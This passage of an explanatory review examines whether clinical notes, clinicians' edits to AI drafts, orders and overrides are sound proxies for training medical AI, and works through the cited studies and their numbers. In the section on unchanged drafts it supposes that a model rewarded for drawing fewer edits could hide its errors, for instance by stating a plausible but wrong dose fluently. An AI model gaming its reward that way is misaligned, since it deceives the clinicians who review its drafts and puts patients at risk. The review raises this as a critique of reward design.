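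Knowing the outcome of a case also affects expert reviewers' judgments. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthesiologists review cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

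With 25,370 stays, chance matters little, but unrecorded differences between patients still matter. Suppose two patients have the same 48 recorded facts, but a nurse notices that one of them has cold, mottled legs, and the doctor rightly gives that patient more vasopressor. If patients like her die more often whatever the dose, the reward model learns that the higher dose was the worse choice. The language model's agreement with the three clinicians does not rule out this error, because the clinicians read the same summaries and also knew how each stay ended.

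It is also unclear whose values the reward reflects. The researchers' instructions rank the outcomes, and the summaries mainly supply the facts to which the language model applies that ranking. The instructions strongly favour a 3 for a patient who leaves for a hospice or chooses comfort care, while a patient who goes to a nursing home with lasting disabilities can earn a 4. If a doctor stops aggressive treatment because her patient, after a long talk, has decided he has had enough, his stay will probably score lower than that of a patient who wanted the same thing but whose doctor continued treatment and sent him to a nursing home with lasting disabilities. The first doctor might consider stopping the best decision she made all month, and her summary might even explain why, but the scale does not take that into account.

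The summaries are still a reasonable source for how a patient fared, with more detail than a record of survival. To grade the decisions, reviewers would need to see the notes written up to each decision but not the outcome. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work add notes written during the stay, which would help as long as the scorer wasn't also shown the outcome.

### Judging an AI tool by the notes

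Researchers also use notes to judge whether AI has improved care. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where a tool called AI Consult uses a language model to comment on the clinician's record of a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the documentation from a sample of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not.

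AI Consult reads the same record that the reviewers later grade, so its warnings can improve the notes without improving the care. Suppose it warns ten clinicians that their notes omit whether a feverish child has a stiff neck. Six go back and check, and four type "no neck stiffness" without checking. The reviewers see ten better notes, but only six children have had better care. This is a realistic worry, because in the emergency departments no one witnessed about half of the documented examinations.

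It applies less to treatment. A clinician who changes a prescription in response to the tool has changed what the patient receives, so the drop in treatment errors is better evidence than any improvement in history-taking. Patients who had seen a clinician with the tool were not significantly more likely to report feeling better, but this measure would not easily detect a difference, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover either way.

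Penda's audit of an earlier version had the same weakness. For each of 100 visits, it compared the record before the clinician consulted the AI with the final record. It gave 64 of the AI's responses a rating of 5, 21 a rating of 4 and 14 a rating of 3, and one visit had too little documentation to analyse. Penda also saw some improvements in care after clinicians received the feedback, but it judged these from the clinicians' notes too. Sending standardized patients to clinics with and without the tool would distinguish better care from better notes, but it would cost much more.

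### Notes drafted by AI scribes

As ambient scribes spread, language models are writing more of the text in clinical notes, so a developer who trains on recent notes may be training on an earlier model's output.

AI scribes' drafts can be considerably worse than what clinicians write. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 scribe tools and 18 human note takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher on all five visits.

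The gap was widest on a visit for back pain, where the humans scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). Across all visits, the scribes' drafts lagged most on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

The comparison disadvantaged the software in some ways. According to The Hospitalist, two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise and one had voices muffled by a mask, and the gaps were wider with the noise and the mask. The human note takers did not have other patients waiting, as they would in a real clinic. Contracts prevented the researchers from reporting on individual vendors, so a low average could hide a good product. The raters judged unedited drafts, which clinicians are supposed to correct before signing.

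How much clinicians correct AI-written notes will vary. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from medical forums on Reddit. One commenter leaves most of the assessments and plans as the AI wrote them. Another found that an AI scribe had recorded a patient's spoken guess about the chance of a cure as the doctor's estimate. Anonymous comments cannot show how common such things are, but the second mistake is a serious problem for anyone using notes to study physicians' values, because a patient's view could be mistaken for the physician's.

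Errors that survive review can build up if developers train each new scribe on notes that clinicians signed after using the last one. Suppose doctors writing for themselves mention the patient's wishes in 80% of the notes where they matter. A scribe trained on those notes omits a tenth of these mentions, and doctors restore half of what it omits, so the signed notes mention the patient's wishes 76% of the time. If the next scribe is trained on the signed notes and the rates of omission and correction stay the same, the figure falls to 72%, and then to 69% after a third round, without anyone deciding that patients' wishes matter less.

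Ambient scribes also let a developer check every symptom in the note against the conversation, much as Berdahl and colleagues did by hand, if the clinic keeps the recording and the patient agrees. Older notes have no recording to check against. Examinations are harder to check because, as Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, points out in The Hospitalist, a scribe can document only what someone says aloud. A recording of the Friday evening visit would show whether the physician asked the man about fever, but not whether she listened to his chest.

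## Clinicians' edits to AI drafts as a proxy

The edits a clinician makes to an AI draft before signing or sending it are more informative than a finished note alone, because nobody can tell from the note which sentences she thought about. If she changed a sentence, she had read it and wanted something else. Edits are also free and plentiful, and they come from experts who are responsible for the real patients involved. Physicians whom a developer pays to compare answers usually have the expertise but not the responsibility.

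Clinicians' edits are a valid proxy for good practice only if clinicians mostly change what is wrong and leave the rest alone. The model must also be able to infer from its input why a change was needed, or it will learn to make similar changes where they don't belong.

### What clinicians change

Most research on edits to scribe notes has been descriptive. According to Jeong and colleagues, earlier studies counted edits by specialty and visit type and sorted them by subject, such as medication, diagnosis or social history. Other researchers measured edit distance, roughly how much of the text changed. Edit distance is easy to compute but a poor measure of an edit's importance. Changing "no fever" to "fever" removes only three characters, while turning a paragraph into bullet points can alter dozens of characters without affecting the patient.

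Jeong and colleagues sort edits by their purpose instead. They studied the assessment and plan in notes from more than 50 specialties, written between 2023 and 2026. A language model split each revision into "atomic" edits, meaning the smallest changes that each have a single reason. The researchers then developed three distinctions:

| Question about the edit | Example of yes | Example of no |
|---|---|---|
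| Does it change clinical content? (clinical or non-clinical) | "Antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | A paragraph becomes a list |
| If so, does the model's input support the change? (grounded or ungrounded) | The clinician adds a diagnosis that was in the input but not in the draft | She adds a test result that the model never received |
| Would most clinicians make it? (global or personal) | She corrects the name of a drug | She puts the patient's problems in the order she prefers |

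The estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit depends on a small manual check. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes. One author then reviewed 20 encounters and confirmed 80% of the flags, and 80% of 57% is 45.6%. With so small a sample, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the share of notes between a third and just over a half. The calculation also ignores ungrounded edits that the tagger missed. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the notes are proprietary. Even if the share is only a third, a model trained on the edited notes would learn from many ungrounded edits.

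### Training on simulated edits

Clinicians' real edits are not publicly available, so Jeong and colleagues tested their effect on training with a semi-synthetic substitute. They built it from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records:

1. Three small language models read the notes from each stay and drafted the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened to the patient.
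2. GPT-5.5 edited each draft until its clinical content matched the summary that a clinician had actually written, then changed the style to match too.
3. A tagger, also built on GPT-5.5, split the changes into atomic edits and classified them.
4. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited drafts. In one version they kept every edit, in another they undid the ungrounded clinical edits, and in a third they undid the personal ones as well.

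Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the simulated edits and considered all of them reasonable.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models, show that clinicians' edits are both promising and risky as a proxy. MEDCON measures how much the medical terms in a draft overlap with those in the clinician's summary.

| Training data | Overlap with clinician's summary (MEDCON, 0 to 1) | Rated accuracy (1 to 5) | Claims supported by earlier notes |
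|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90% |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75% |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88% |

After training on all the edits, the model covered more of what a clinician would cover, but it also made more claims that its input did not support. A developer who checked only its resemblance to clinicians' summaries would have thought it much improved. The model trained with the ungrounded edits undone kept nearly all of the gain in resemblance and lost little accuracy.

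The other two models showed broadly the same pattern. Nurse practitioners also compared drafts for ten stays. In eight of them, they judged the original model's draft better grounded than the draft from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

Even an imperfect filter can help. When the researchers undid a random half of the ungrounded edits, Qwen's rated accuracy was 2.40, better than 1.94. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, the rating was 2.85.

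Fine-tuning on summaries that clinicians wrote themselves also made all three models less grounded on every measure. So the problem arises because clinicians include things they know that are missing from the model's input, whether they are editing a draft or writing their own summary.

Filtering appears to do almost no harm in the table, but this is partly a result of the test's design. Before measuring overlap, the researchers removed from the clinicians' summaries every claim that reviewers had found unsupported by earlier notes. This was a sensible way to avoid giving a model credit for lucky guesses, but it also meant that a model could not lose marks for omitting the information that the filter had taken out, however useful to the next doctor.

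The simulated editor, GPT-5.5, is also far more diligent than a real one. It added to each of Qwen's drafts until the draft contained everything in the clinician's own summary, which increased the average length from 107 words to 305. A busy physician is unlikely to triple the length of a draft that is good enough. Jeong and colleagues don't claim to reproduce editing under real working conditions. Their experiment is good evidence of what ungrounded edits do to a model, but it can't show what happens when clinicians leave mistakes in the drafts.

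All the authors have worked at Abridge, which collects a great many clinician edits and so benefits from the conclusion that edits are valuable once filtered. The poor results for unfiltered edits are easier to believe because they go against the company's interest.

### Grounded edits and good edits

An edit can be grounded without being good. The physician who deleted the sentence saying that most sinus infections clear up without antibiotics may have acted from judgement, habit, haste or unrecorded knowledge of the patient. A tagger would have the same draft, edited message and chart in all four cases, so it has no basis for distinguishing them. Keeping the deletion would train the model on hasty edits as well as thoughtful ones, while undoing it would remove both from the training data.

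Ungrounded edits can also be right, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer can learn from them even if they are unsuitable for training. If clinicians keep adding test results that they received by phone, the developer should give the model those results rather than discard the edits or train the model to guess.

Undoing an edit also carries a risk, because the filter restores the draft's original words. Suppose a draft recommends ibuprofen for back pain, and the physician changes it to paracetamol because the patient told her that ibuprofen had given him a bleeding ulcer. The input doesn't mention the ulcer, so the filter treats the edit as ungrounded and undoes it, and the model trains on the ibuprofen recommendation that she rejected.

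That might be defensible if ibuprofen was a reasonable choice given the model's input. But in 20% to 25% of the cases checked, the tagger disagreed with clinicians about whether an edit was grounded. If the chart did mention the ulcer and the tagger missed it, training would reinforce a dangerous recommendation. A developer could avoid this by leaving the disputed passage out of the training objective, so the model learns from neither version.

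The distinction between global and personal edits is even less reliable. The tagger matched the experts on 13 of 25 edits, or 52%. The researchers had chosen a nearly even mix of edits that the tagger called global and personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. The experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. For two of the three models, undoing the edits tagged as personal also made the summaries less like clinicians' own, so some of those edits were probably worth learning from.

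Even a perfect tagger would not solve this, because an edit that most clinicians would make is usual practice by definition. If nine out of ten physicians delete the advice about waiting before taking an antibiotic, and only one in ten adds what the patient is most afraid of, the tagger will correctly label the deletion global and the addition personal, and the filter will remove only the addition. Removing personal edits is a reasonable way to stop a model from picking up one doctor's fondness for bullet points, but when the edits concern care, it means the model learns whatever the majority does.

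### Predicting how much a clinician would edit

Edits also depend on who makes them. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured this for replies to patients' portal messages at a rural US hospital system. They predicted the edits, rather than observing them, by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message without seeing the draft.

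Their measure, edit-F1, starts by splitting the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a small language model looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. Let $M$ be the number of matches, $A$ the number of sentences she would have to add and $D$ the number she would have to delete. Then:

$$\text{edit-F1} = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

Suppose a patient writes that she has an itchy rash. In four sentences, the clinician sympathises, asks when the rash began, asks about new medicines, and tells her to call an ambulance if her tongue swells. The AI draft has six sentences. Two contain the sympathy and the warning about swelling, and the other four suggest a cause, an antihistamine, a moisturiser and cooler showers. That makes two matches, two additions and four deletions, for a score of 4/10, or 0.40.

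The matching model made the same decision as human annotators on 96% of 50 test cases, so the counts are probably sound, but their implications for workload are less clear. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, if additions and deletions count equally. In the example, the clinician makes six changes, 40% fewer than the ten needed to delete the whole draft and write her own reply. But if she had ignored the draft instead of deleting it, she would have written only four sentences.

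If deleting a sentence and writing one count as equal work, a draft saves work only if more than half of it is usable. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, produced drafts that were about 20% usable. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one, which lowers the threshold below half, but the clinician also has to read the draft, which raises it.

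Tests in working clinics suggest that AI drafts save clinicians little time, if any. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts, nearly always edited the ones they used, and did not consistently save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer messages.

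Gemini's overall score was low, at 0.26, but another clinician's reply would have needed about as much editing. A physician and two nurses answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 0.24.

One of these messages came from a patient whose allergy medicines were not working. One clinician asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped in the past. Another asked about fever, shortness of breath, other symptoms, new medicines and changed doses, then told the patient to make an appointment. Either clinician would probably have rewritten most of the other's reply if she had received it as a draft. A developer would then have recorded her edits as corrections, even though the draft was acceptable.

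A clinician's edits therefore reflect both problems with the draft and her differences from her colleagues. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models should adapt to individual clinicians. That would save effort, and it makes sense for tone and length. But if models also adapted their medical content, a clinician who never asks about other medicines would get drafts that omit the question.

### Replies written with and without time pressure

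Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, told Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* that doctors like him can get about 500 messages a week and end up answering them until 9:30 at night. The replies that clinicians send under these conditions might differ from those they would write with more time. To find out, Seegmiller and colleagues collected three sets:

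- 196 clinicians had sent replies to 300 real messages through the portal in the ordinary course of work.
- Four primary care nurses wrote replies to another 300 real messages. The researchers paid them $50 for every ten, which they expected to take an hour, and asked what they would include if they had unlimited time.
- An experienced primary care physician wrote replies on the same terms to 100 semi-synthetic messages, which a language model had generated from a few real ones.

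The researchers also fine-tuned three small language models on 144,000 real replies from the same portal. This table shows what share of the replies in each set, and of the drafts across the three fine-tuned models, contained each kind of content.

| Content | Sent in real time | Paid nurses | Paid physician | Fine-tuned models' drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81% | 76% | 99% | 97% |
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% | 2% |
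| Questions about medicines | 2% | 9% | 79% | 2% |
| Explanation of the medical problem | 38% | 31% | 33% | 23% |
| Treatment plan or instructions | 27% | 24% | 5% | 26% |
| What to do if things get worse | 3% | 7% | 56% | 2% |

The models' drafts rarely include advice about what to do if things get worse, which the researchers call contingency planning. The models seem to have learned this during fine-tuning, because most of the replies they were trained on gave no such advice. Averaged over the three sets, it appears in 2% of the drafts and 22% of clinicians' replies, but the physician accounts for most of that 22%. In the replies that clinicians really sent, the figure is 3%. The gap between 2% and 3% means little, because the software that sorted the sentences is least reliable on this kind of content.

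Time pressure may not explain the missing advice, because the sets also differ in other ways. The paid clinicians filled in a form with a separate box for each kind of content, including one for "a backup/red flag plan", which would encourage them to include one. The physician's messages were also semi-synthetic, and may have described new symptoms more often than real messages do, many of which concern appointments or test results.

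The nurses' replies are the fairest comparison because the nurses also answered real messages. They gave advice in case the patient got worse slightly more often than clinicians at work did (7% against 3%). They asked about symptoms much more often (23% against 5%), although their replies were about the same length on average (53 words against 55).

Even that difference could have several causes. A busy clinician may skip the questions because she would have to handle each reply, which the nurses in the study never had to do. Or she may prefer to ask by phone, which the portal would not record.

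Clinicians may also leave out advice about worsening symptoms deliberately. Some told the researchers that its benefits don't outweigh the burden it places on patients. Of the 40 messages that three clinicians answered, none got such advice from all three, even though the clinicians had the same form and plenty of time. So the paid replies are probably closer than the real ones to what clinicians would endorse, but they don't show that clinicians share a single standard that time pressure keeps them from meeting.

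The choice of reference replies also affected which training method looked better. Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned models on real replies, then trained them further with direct preference optimization. Another language model created the preference pairs by adding one kind of content to a reply for the better version and removing it for the worse one. The list of content types came partly from interviews in which clinicians described an ideal reply.

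This training raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 29%, and the share with advice about worsening symptoms from 2% to 25%. The researchers scored whether drafts contained the same kinds of content as clinicians' replies. The training raised the score from 0.50 to 0.58 when they used the physician's replies for comparison, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 when they used replies that busy clinicians had sent in real time. A developer who relied on the real-time replies would have picked the model without this training, which asked fewer questions.

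For the same reason, busy clinicians' edits may not show that a draft asks too few questions. A clinician who rarely asks about symptoms in her own replies is unlikely to add such questions to a draft. Reviewers with an explicit standard do notice the gap. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, which judged AI replies by principles of good communication, listed information gathering as a limitation of 52 of 139 replies to general messages.

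Old replies can also reflect outdated guidelines. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) points out that models built on stored replies miss any guideline changes made after the data were collected. A model trained on 2022 replies about sinusitis would not reflect the recent advice to consider watchful waiting even in severe cases. Fresh edits could correct that, provided the clinicians making them have read the new guideline.

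### Drafts that clinicians leave unchanged

Clinicians leave much of the draft text they receive unedited, but not all of it should be counted as approved. Seegmiller and colleagues call AI drafting "irresponsible" if low-quality parts of a draft reach patients unedited. Their evidence that drafts can contain clinically significant errors includes work by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) on AI in primary care messaging.

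An unchanged sentence is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the clinician may not have read it. The table compares a clinician who reads carefully with one who skims, assuming that 10% of the sentences in a set of drafts are wrong.

| | Reads carefully | Skims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong sentences she changes | 60% | 20% |
| Share of sound sentences she changes | 5% | 2% |
| Chance that a changed sentence was wrong | 57% | 53% |
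| Chance that an unchanged sentence is wrong | 4.5% | 8.3% |

When the careful reader changes a sentence, the chance that it was wrong jumps from 10% to 57%. When she leaves one alone, the chance falls only to 4.5%. Skimming hardly affects the value of her corrections, but it makes her acceptance almost worthless, since 8.3% is barely better than the 10% she started with. (These rates are invented, and a clinician who mostly edits for style would make corrections less informative too.)

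Acceptance is even weaker evidence about what a draft leaves out. A clinician who reads "take two tablets four times a day" can spot a wrong dose. But if the draft doesn't tell the patient to seek help for a swollen tongue, the clinician has to think of that warning unprompted.

A clinician may also leave in a sentence she dislikes because removing it isn't worth the trouble. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, physicians' complaints about AI replies included an overly nice tone, yet in the examples physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and changed the substance. A developer could easily conclude from those messages that physicians endorse the tone.

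How much this matters depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the final text gives unchanged sentences the same weight as corrected ones. If a physician changes two of twenty sentences, nine-tenths of the training target is the model's own writing, including any mistakes she missed. Direct preference optimization compares the final text with the draft, so passages that appear in both largely cancel out, and an unedited draft contributes nothing. It is therefore safer when clinicians are rushed, although it still rewards ungrounded additions.

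Using the number of edits as a score would be worse than either method. Clinicians may send a draft unchanged because it is good or because its mistakes are hard to see, so a model rewarded for avoiding edits could raise its score by making its mistakes harder to see. For example, a fluent sentence with a plausible but wrong dose would score better than a clumsy one with an obvious error.

Researchers could test how reliably a physician's acceptance of a draft indicates that it is correct by planting known errors in a simulation, where no patient can be harmed, and counting how many the physicians correct. If physicians caught 90% of wrong doses but only 20% of missing warnings, a developer would have some reason to trust the doses in unedited drafts but very little reason to trust that the warnings were complete. The physicians would have to work at their usual pace, with the usual number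 of messages waiting. Otherwise they would read more carefully than they do in practice, and the test would overstate how many errors they catch.

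## Orders, overrides and activity logs as a proxy

Orders are better evidence of what clinicians did than notes are, because a physician can document a chest examination she never did, whereas ordering an antibiotic results in a prescription for the patient. Some researchers go further and argue that clinicians' actions reflect medical knowledge that nobody has written down.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used 42.9 million hospital admissions to train models on administrative data alone, such as patients' ages and first-day charges. When comparing a patient who died in hospital with one who survived, the best model gave the patient who died the higher risk score 89% of the time, close to published results for models that use the full record. Physicians' suspicions help explain this result. *Behind the paper machine learning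 for patient risk stratification* gives the example of a troponin test, which physicians order when they already suspect a heart attack, so the order itself predicts the diagnosis.

The order does not include what made the physician suspicious, though. A model that has learned to predict a heart attack from a troponin order is no help to a physician who hasn't thought of ordering the test.

### Learning from the best clinicians' orders

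Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, argue that textbooks, studies and guidelines contain only a tiny fraction of what clinicians know, so a model trained on text learns only "textbook" medicine. This resembles the argument from mindlines, but they add a way to choose which clinicians to imitate:

1. Train a model on the records of all clinicians to predict each next action from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next fragment of text.
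2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on each clinician who has treated enough patients.
3. Estimate which clinician would get the best outcome for each type of patient.
4. For a new patient, use the copy that imitates that clinician.

The third step chooses a clinician $d^*$ by this rule:

$$d^*(I) = \arg\max_j \; E[Y \mid J=j,\, I]$$

Here $I$ is everything on record about the patient before a clinician takes over, $J$ is the clinician and $Y$ is the outcome, where higher is better. The rule picks the clinician $j$ whose patients with the same record have the best average outcome.

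The proposal compares clinicians instead of treatments because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, which makes the treatment look harmful. But a patient who arrives at an emergency department often gets whichever doctor is free. If the choice of doctor is as good as random among patients with similar records, differences in the patients' outcomes between doctors come from the doctors themselves.

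The method also assumes that one clinician is in charge until the outcome is known, and that clinicians affect outcomes only through recorded actions. Both assumptions are often false, as Knecht and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose one physician's patients have fewer complications because she explains clearly which symptoms need urgent care, while her orders are the same as everyone else's. The method would correctly rank her as the best but then copy her orders, which had nothing to do with her success. It also doesn't identify which of her actions matter, so it would copy her useless habits along with the useful ones.

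Luck can also make a clinician look better than her peers. Suppose 100 equally good clinicians each treat 200 patients, and 90% of all patients recover. By chance alone, the clinician with the best record will have a recovery rate of about 95%. Checking her results on fresh patients would show that she had been lucky, and the paper calls for splitting the data in this way, but a developer would still not know whom to copy.

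So far, Knecht and colleagues have carried out only the first step. They trained a small model on 180,000 emergency visits in San Francisco, using about 900 common actions. The model's input included earlier actions but not their results, so it might show that a doctor had ordered a troponin test but not whether the level was high. The model typically ranked the doctor's next action above 89% of the alternatives, which leaves roughly 100 actions ranked higher. The experiment shows that sequences of orders are partly predictable, but it doesn't test whether the method can find the best clinicians or whether imitating them would help patients.

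### Choosing teachers by their patients' survival

Jonathan Chen's group at Stanford had already studied this kind of learning while building OrderRex, which suggests orders to doctors based on what other doctors did for similar patients. According to Stanford's account of the 2018 study, the group tested whether the software should learn from all doctors or only from good ones. They identified good doctors by comparing the number of a doctor's patients who died within 30 days with the number a statistical model predicted.

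Of 1,822 clinicians at a teaching hospital, 397 had unusually low patient mortality. The researchers trained one version of the software on 1,046 of these clinicians' patients and another on 5,230 patients of clinicians of all kinds. They compared the orders each version suggested with two references: clinical guidelines for six common reasons for admission, and the care of patients who had done better than expected. The scores below are the chance that the software ranks an order that belongs in the reference above one that doesn't.

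| Source of the suggestions | Match with guidelines | Match with care of patients who did well |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Order sets written by the hospital | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Training the software on "better" doctors made what it learned slightly worse. Chen attributes this to individual doctors' odd choices averaging out in a large group. But the larger group also supplied five times as many patients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the doctors' quality from the effect of the amount of data.

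The low-mortality clinicians' orders may also have differed little from those of other clinicians. Many clinicians care for each hospital patient, and those at one hospital share wards, colleagues and order sets. In a related comparison, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018) found that order patterns learned from teams with and without trainees differed somewhat but produced similar top results.

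The match with guidelines is encouraging evidence that usual practice is sound for common admissions, but the score is not very sensitive to unnecessary care. If there were 1,000 orders that the guidelines don't recommend, and the software ranked 30 useless ones above everything else because doctors order them so often, its score would fall by only 0.03. Death rates also can't show whether sinus pain is treated well, because hardly anyone dies of it.

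### Rewarding agreement with the documented treatment

A developer can also accept that each order is only one of several reasonable choices and try to allow for that in the reward. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, did this with the records of 950 patients in San Francisco. (The lead author is Li-Ching Chen, not Jonathan Chen.) Their model starts with a one-line summary of a patient and has to ask for further facts before it recommends a first treatment. Another language model then compares its work with the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning, and gives scores from 0 to 5 for the facts it gathered, the treatment it chose and the reasons it gave. The reward is:

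$$\frac{r_{\text{facts}} + r_{\text{treatment}} + r_{\text{reasons}}}{15} - 0.2\,e - 0.4\,m$$

The penalty $e$ is 1 if the model made a formatting error and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if it ran out of turns without recommending anything.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the documented treatment may not be the only defensible one, but they prefer it to guidelines as a reference. Oncologists depart from guidelines to suit particular patients, and a model could learn from those departures. The judge can give substantial credit to a clinically equivalent treatment to reduce the penalty for reasonable disagreement.

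Partial credit helps when two treatments are interchangeable, but not when the right choice depends on something missing from the record. Oxaliplatin, a common drug for colon cancer, can leave patients with numb fingers. Suppose an oncologist omits it because her patient is a violinist, but doesn't record the reason. A model that includes the drug may have made the best decision the record supports, yet the judge might give it a reward of 0.60 and give 0.87 to an attempt that happens to omit the drug. Training compares several attempts at the same case and reinforces those with higher rewards, so the model learns to omit oxaliplatin for patients with similar records.

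Asking about his work might not help, because the software that answers the model's questions always returns the closest item it has, even when the requested fact is missing.

After training, the model's reward was 80% higher than before and 19% higher than that of GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model. The reward measures agreement with the oncologists' records, so these gains show that the model came closer to the decisions documented at one institution, but do not show that patients would do better.

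### Five reasons for an override

An override is more informative than an order alone because it includes an option that the clinician turned down. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using each override as a preference pair, with the clinician's action as the better answer and the software's recommendation as the worse one. The researchers work at the company Altitude and developed the idea while trying to improve clinicians' skills in a live deployment.

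Their main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started a patient on the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only the internist assessed whether it suited the patient.

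To avoid such mistakes, Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each with its own effect on training.

| Type | Example | What the override should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the clinician that he doesn't take his tablets, which isn't in the chart | The information the model has about patients |
| Judgement | An internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
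| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing (the developer leaves it out) |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's description of the organisation |
| Capability | The clinician has never started anyone on the drug | The estimate of that clinician's skill, and perhaps the help the software offers |

These types cover most of the possible reasons for the antibiotic on Friday evening. Considered judgement, haste and unrecorded knowledge each have a row, but habit does not. Singh and colleagues come close to including habit when they divide a clinician's capability into "execution" (whether she can carry out the treatment safely) and "alignment" (whether her default practice is directed at good outcomes for patients).

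Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the software would have to infer the type from how the clinician's action differs from the recommendation, what she has done before, what skilled colleagues do and any reason she selected from a menu. These clues can mislead. If a clinician repeatedly rejects the same advice, Singh and colleagues consider lack of skill more likely, but she could be the only person who has noticed that the advice is wrong.

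### Giving skilled clinicians more weight

The proposal extends the preference formula with the patient's state $s$, the organisational context $c$ (mainly how the insurer pays) and the clinician's capability $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1 and can differ between areas of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers her own action $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is:

$$P(a' \succ r \mid s,c,\kappa) = \sigma\big((\beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c) - R(s,r,c)]\big)$$

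$R$ is the value of an action. The factor $\beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$ makes skilled clinicians' choices follow $R$ more closely and also weights each clinician's choices during training.

The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer heart failure patients because they lack the skill to start the drug, an ordinary reward model will score referral higher, and the software will stop recommending the drug even though it works.

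Whether the weighting prevents this depends on two constants, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, and the paper doesn't give their values. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 have a capability of 0.9. If both constants are 1, the total weight is 42 against the drug (35 × 1.2) and 28.5 in favour (15 × 1.9), so the model still learns the wrong choice. If $\beta_1$ is raised to 5, the totals are 70 against and 82.5 in favour, so the model learns to favour the drug.

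The formula also doesn't fit the paper's own example. It treats low skill as noise, which can move a clinician's choices towards 50/50 but not beyond. If the drug is better, even the least skilled clinicians should override it less than half the time, yet 80% of early-career nurse practitioners in the example override it. The formula needs a separate term for their lack of confidence, because it biases their choices in one direction, much as time pressure biased Dr Lund towards prescribing.

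Estimating capability is also circular, because the method rates clinicians by how well the current reward model predicts their choices, uses those ratings to update the reward model, and repeats. If the first reward model favours referral, the nurse practitioner will look more skilled than the internist. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues would start with estimates based on credentials and experience, and reject a finished model if the actions it prefers are associated with worse patient outcomes. They also warn that once software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, which removes the evidence needed to correct a mistake.

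Including the payment contract in the value of an action is harder to defend. A clinic paid per visit may well refer more patients, but how it is paid doesn't change what a patient needs. The paper itself describes starting the drug in primary care as clinically correct for this patient. It would make more sense to use the contract to explain why clinicians depart from good practice than to help define it.

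Singh and colleagues propose this method but prove no theorem about it and report no simulation or trial, though they say validation is under way. The override rates in their examples are illustrative. They also have not shown that training settles on a stable answer when the software has to classify the overrides as well.

### Reviews of overridden medication alerts

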